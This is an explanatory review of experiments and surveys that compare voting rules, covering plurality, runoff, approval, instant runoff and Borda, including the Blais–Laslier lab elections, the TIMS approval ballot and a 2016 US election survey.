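In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009) used larger groups and more candidates. Their 734 participants came from laboratory subject pools in Paris and Montreal and from first-year political science classes in Lille. Groups of 21 or 63 voted on five candidates at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. The participants' own positions were spread evenly along the same line. After the session, the researchers drew one election at random and paid each person 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between that person's position and the winner's.

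The candidate at 10 is the Condorcet winner. Each group held four elections in a row under each rule it used. All 23 groups used plurality and plurality with runoff, six also used approval, and four also used instant runoff.

| Rule | Elections | Condorcet winner elected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 49 |
| Plurality with runoff | 92 | 54 |
| Approval | 24 | 79 |
| Instant runoff | 16 | 0 |

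In this experiment, the voting rule made a large difference to the result. There is at least a 79 per cent chance that a randomly chosen approval election and a randomly chosen instant-runoff election had different winners, even though the candidates and the spread of voters were the same.

Instant runoff never elected the centrist because participants mostly ranked the candidates sincerely. About nine in ten pairs of candidates on their ballots were in the order that matched their payoffs. When a group of 21 ranks sincerely, each candidate is the first choice of four or five people. When the candidates at 1 and 19 drop out, their votes go to the moderates at 6 and 14, which leaves the centrist in last place. The researchers thought strategic voting under this rule was too complicated for the participants to work out.

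Voters adapted to approval voting. In each group's first two approval elections, 12 in total, the centrist won only seven times, but the centrist won all of the last 12. A simple strategy correctly predicted about 87 per cent of voters' decisions to approve a candidate or not. Under this strategy, a voter approves every candidate they prefer to the leading candidate, and approves the leader only if they prefer the leader to the runner-up.

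Plurality voters also became more strategic. The share who voted for the nearest candidate fell from 69 per cent in the first election to 45 per cent in the fourth, as votes gathered on two candidates. Support was almost evenly divided in the first election, so the leading two depended largely on chance and only sometimes included the centrist. Plurality's results therefore became more decisive, but not reliably closer to those of the Condorcet methods.

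Van der Straeten and colleagues used the same elections to compare recounting votes under a different rule with holding elections under that rule. They recounted the votes cast under plurality as if the rule had been plurality with runoff, then looked at the elections held under that rule.

| Votes cast under | Rule used to count them | Condorcet winner elected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Plurality | 49 |
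| Plurality | Plurality with runoff | 71 |
| Plurality with runoff | Plurality with runoff | 58 |

The last figure is slightly higher than the 54 per cent above because it assumes that the centrist won every runoff he reached, when he won more than 95 per cent of them. By the recount, adding a runoff would raise the centrist's chances by 22 percentage points. When people voted under that rule, the gain was only 9 points and not statistically significant. The change in voters' behaviour lowered his chances by 13 points, although the evidence for this drop is also weak when each series of four elections counts as one observation. On this measure, the two rules differed more in the recount than in use.

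Two candidates reach a runoff, so participants treated three candidates as having a chance instead of two. Supporters of the extreme candidates then switched to the moderate on their own side, and the centrist came third more often. The centrist's chance of winning fell from 67 per cent in the first runoff election to 48 per cent in the fourth.

Few participants saw how to avoid this. A voter at position 7 earns 19 if the candidate at 6 wins, 17 if the centrist wins and 13 if the candidate at 14 wins. In a runoff between the two moderates, each is equally likely to win, so the voter earns 16 on average, compared with 17 in a runoff that includes the centrist. The voter therefore does better by helping the centrist into the runoff, but 80 per cent of the people at positions 7 and 13 voted for the nearer moderate.

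The loss of 13 points probably exaggerates what would happen in a public election. Van der Straeten and colleagues point out that their subjects were students with money at stake who repeated the same election four times, so they had more reason and more opportunity to vote strategically. The effect also depends on the candidates. An experiment by Rebecca Morton and Thomas Rietz found that when a majority is split between two candidates, as in Iowa, a runoff makes a Condorcet loser less likely to win. At least one of the majority's two candidates always reaches the runoff and can expect the whole majority's support.

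### Straw polls and turnout

A voting method can affect a decision even when the vote isn't binding. In one experiment, 93 groups held an unofficial vote before making a decision, using plurality, ranked-choice voting or multivoting, which gives each person several votes. According to the University of Washington's *New study shows how voting methods affect group decision making* (2022), groups that used multivoting were 50 per cent more likely to identify the correct option than groups that used either of the other methods. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent.

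The vote was unofficial, so the method can only have mattered through what members learned from the result and did next. The task also had a correct answer, unlike an election in which people want different things. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how groups pool information than about how often voting rules agree.

The rule may also influence who votes. In *Vote to Give* (Liu 2024), a field experiment, people voted in contests between charities. Those who used instant runoff were more likely to take part in later contests, by up to 11 percentage points depending on the contest. Recounting the same ballots under different rules misses any such effect because the voters stay the same.

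### Two ballots in one election

Some organisations have asked their members to fill in two kinds of ballot at once. In 1985, The Institute of Management Sciences (TIMS), a professional society, sent its members an experimental approval ballot along with the official plurality ballot. Two of the three contests had three candidates for one office, and the other had five candidates for two positions.

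Fishburn and Little (1988), in *An experiment in approval voting*, found that approval voting would have elected a different winner than plurality in two of the three contests. In both, the approval winner had broader support than the plurality winner. Neither was a case of the vote splitting that advocates of approval voting usually warn about, in which two similar candidates divide a majority's votes and let a minority's candidate win under plurality.

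The researchers could compare the two ballots directly, so they did not have to guess whom members would approve. But only the plurality ballot counted, so members had no reason to vote strategically on the approval ballot. The candidates had entered and campaigned for a plurality election. Three contests are also far too few to estimate how often the two rules disagree.

TIMS adopted approval voting in 1988, when it had about 7,000 members. *Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies* (Brams and Fishburn, 1992) lists other societies that adopted it at about the same time, including the Mathematical Association of America, with about 30,000 members, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with about 300,000.

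### Rankings inferred from approvals

In *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) analysed ballots from ten three-candidate elections and mock elections in these three societies and several British professional organisations. Seven of the ten met the conditions of their method. In those seven, they found that approval voting would always have elected the Borda winner, with strong evidence that it would also have elected the Condorcet winner where there was one. Only one of the seven sets of ballots was compatible with a majority cycle.

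The rankings in this study are inferred, because voters only ticked names. A ballot that approves A alone shows that A is first, and a ballot that approves A and B shows that C is last. Inferring full rankings from these ballots requires assuming that the number of candidates people approve is unrelated to how they rank them. Under that assumption, the ballots approving one candidate give each candidate's share of first places in the whole electorate, and those approving two give each candidate's share of last places.

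Many sets of rankings can produce the same shares of first and last places. In each column below, A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of first places and 30, 30 and 40 per cent of last places.

| Ranking | First possibility (%) | Second possibility (%) | Third possibility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 25 | 18 | 32 |
| ACB | 15 | 22 | 8 |
| BAC | 15 | 22 | 8 |
| BCA | 20 | 13 | 27 |
| CAB | 15 | 8 | 22 |
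| CBA | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| *Condorcet winner* | A | B | None |

Borda elects A in all three columns because a candidate's Borda score depends only on its number of first, second and last places. Under the method's assumption, approval ballots therefore determine the Borda winner but may not determine the Condorcet winner, so a single set of ballots could be compatible with a cycle without proving that there was one.

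The same assumption accounts for part of the agreement between approval and Borda. Suppose a share *p* of voters approve one candidate and a share *q* approve two, whatever their rankings. A candidate then receives approvals from a share *p* + *q* of the voters who rank it first and a share *q* of those who rank it second, so approval becomes a scoring rule in which a second place is worth *q*/(*p* + *q*) of a first. If equal numbers approve one and two candidates, the value is ½ and approval is identical to Borda. The seven elections passed a test of the method, which gives its assumption some support, but agreement between the rules in these elections is still weaker evidence than agreement between two counts of rankings that voters wrote down themselves.

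At the end of a 2010 workshop on voting procedures in Normandy, 22 specialists voted on the best rule for electing the mayor of their town. They nominated 18 rules and approved 3.55 each on average, but their approval ballots did not record how they ranked the rules. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports that approval voting won with 15 approvals, followed by instant runoff with 10, Copeland with 9 and Kemeny with 8. Borda had 4 and plurality had none.

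Laslier also scored the ballots in other ways, including one that gave each voter a single point to divide equally among the rules they approved. Approval voting still came first, but Copeland overtook instant runoff for second place. The ballots don't show whether approval voting was the Condorcet winner. Eight voters approved it but not instant runoff, and three did the reverse. The other 11 approved both or neither, so their preference between the two is unknown. If all 11 preferred instant runoff, instant runoff would have beaten approval voting 14 to 8.

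The participants improvised the vote, and some took the electorate to be the city council while others took it to be the whole town. There was no obvious front-runner, and Laslier believes most approvals were sincere. The list included several similar Condorcet-consistent rules. Their supporters might have split their votes among these rules in a plurality election, but under approval voting they could approve more than one. The vote measured these specialists' opinions of the rules, and a rule that none of them approved may still usually elect the same mayor as the others.

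### Surveys with real parties and candidates

In *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019) used an online survey about the 2015 parliamentary election in the Austrian state of Styria. They compared traditional rules with several forms of evaluative voting, in which voters grade the options, and tested the results by bootstrapping. The rules largely agreed, and majority cycles mattered little. The researchers saw this as support for the economist Gordon Tullock's claim that many problems in social choice theory do not show up in practice. But because they applied all the rules to the same stated preferences, the survey cannot show whether Styrians would have voted differently under another rule.

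In a survey just before the 2016 US presidential election, a representative sample of over 2,000 people filled in plurality, approval, ranked-choice and range ballots. They could rank up to three candidates on the ranked ballot, and they scored each candidate from 0 to 5 on the range ballot. The survey used two lists, one of four candidates who actually ran and another that added five more, including Bernie Sanders. The researchers describe the survey in ProMarket. One of their institutions, the Center for Election Science, campaigns for approval voting.

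| Candidate | Plurality, 4 candidates (%) | Plurality, 9 candidates (%) | Approval, 4 candidates (%) | Approval, 9 candidates (%) | Range, 4 candidates | Range, 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 47.7 | 31.4 | 50.1 | 39.8 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| Trump | 40.5 | 27.8 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Sanders | – | 20.0 | – | 39.3 | – | 2.72 |
| Johnson | 8.3 | 4.5 | 20.7 | 12.2 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
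| Stein | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 1.30 | 1.21 |

With four candidates, Hillary Clinton came first under plurality, approval and range. With nine candidates, she won under plurality and ranked-choice voting, but Bernie Sanders won under range. Under approval, Clinton and Sanders were half a percentage point apart, which the researchers treat as a tie.

The lists also affected how people used the approval ballot. Clinton's average range score was almost the same on both lists, but her approval fell from 50 to 40 per cent on the longer one. Some people may have approved Clinton in a field of four but not when a candidate they liked better was available. A recount that applied one fixed approval cut-off to both lists would have missed this change.

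The survey also shows how the choice of candidates can make voting rules appear to agree. The three rules in the table all favoured Clinton on the four-candidate list, which left out Sanders, who had lost the Democratic primaries. Under range voting, he would have had more reason to also run in the general election. The survey can't show that he would have won, since the responses did not affect who took office and he had not faced the scrutiny of a general-election campaign.
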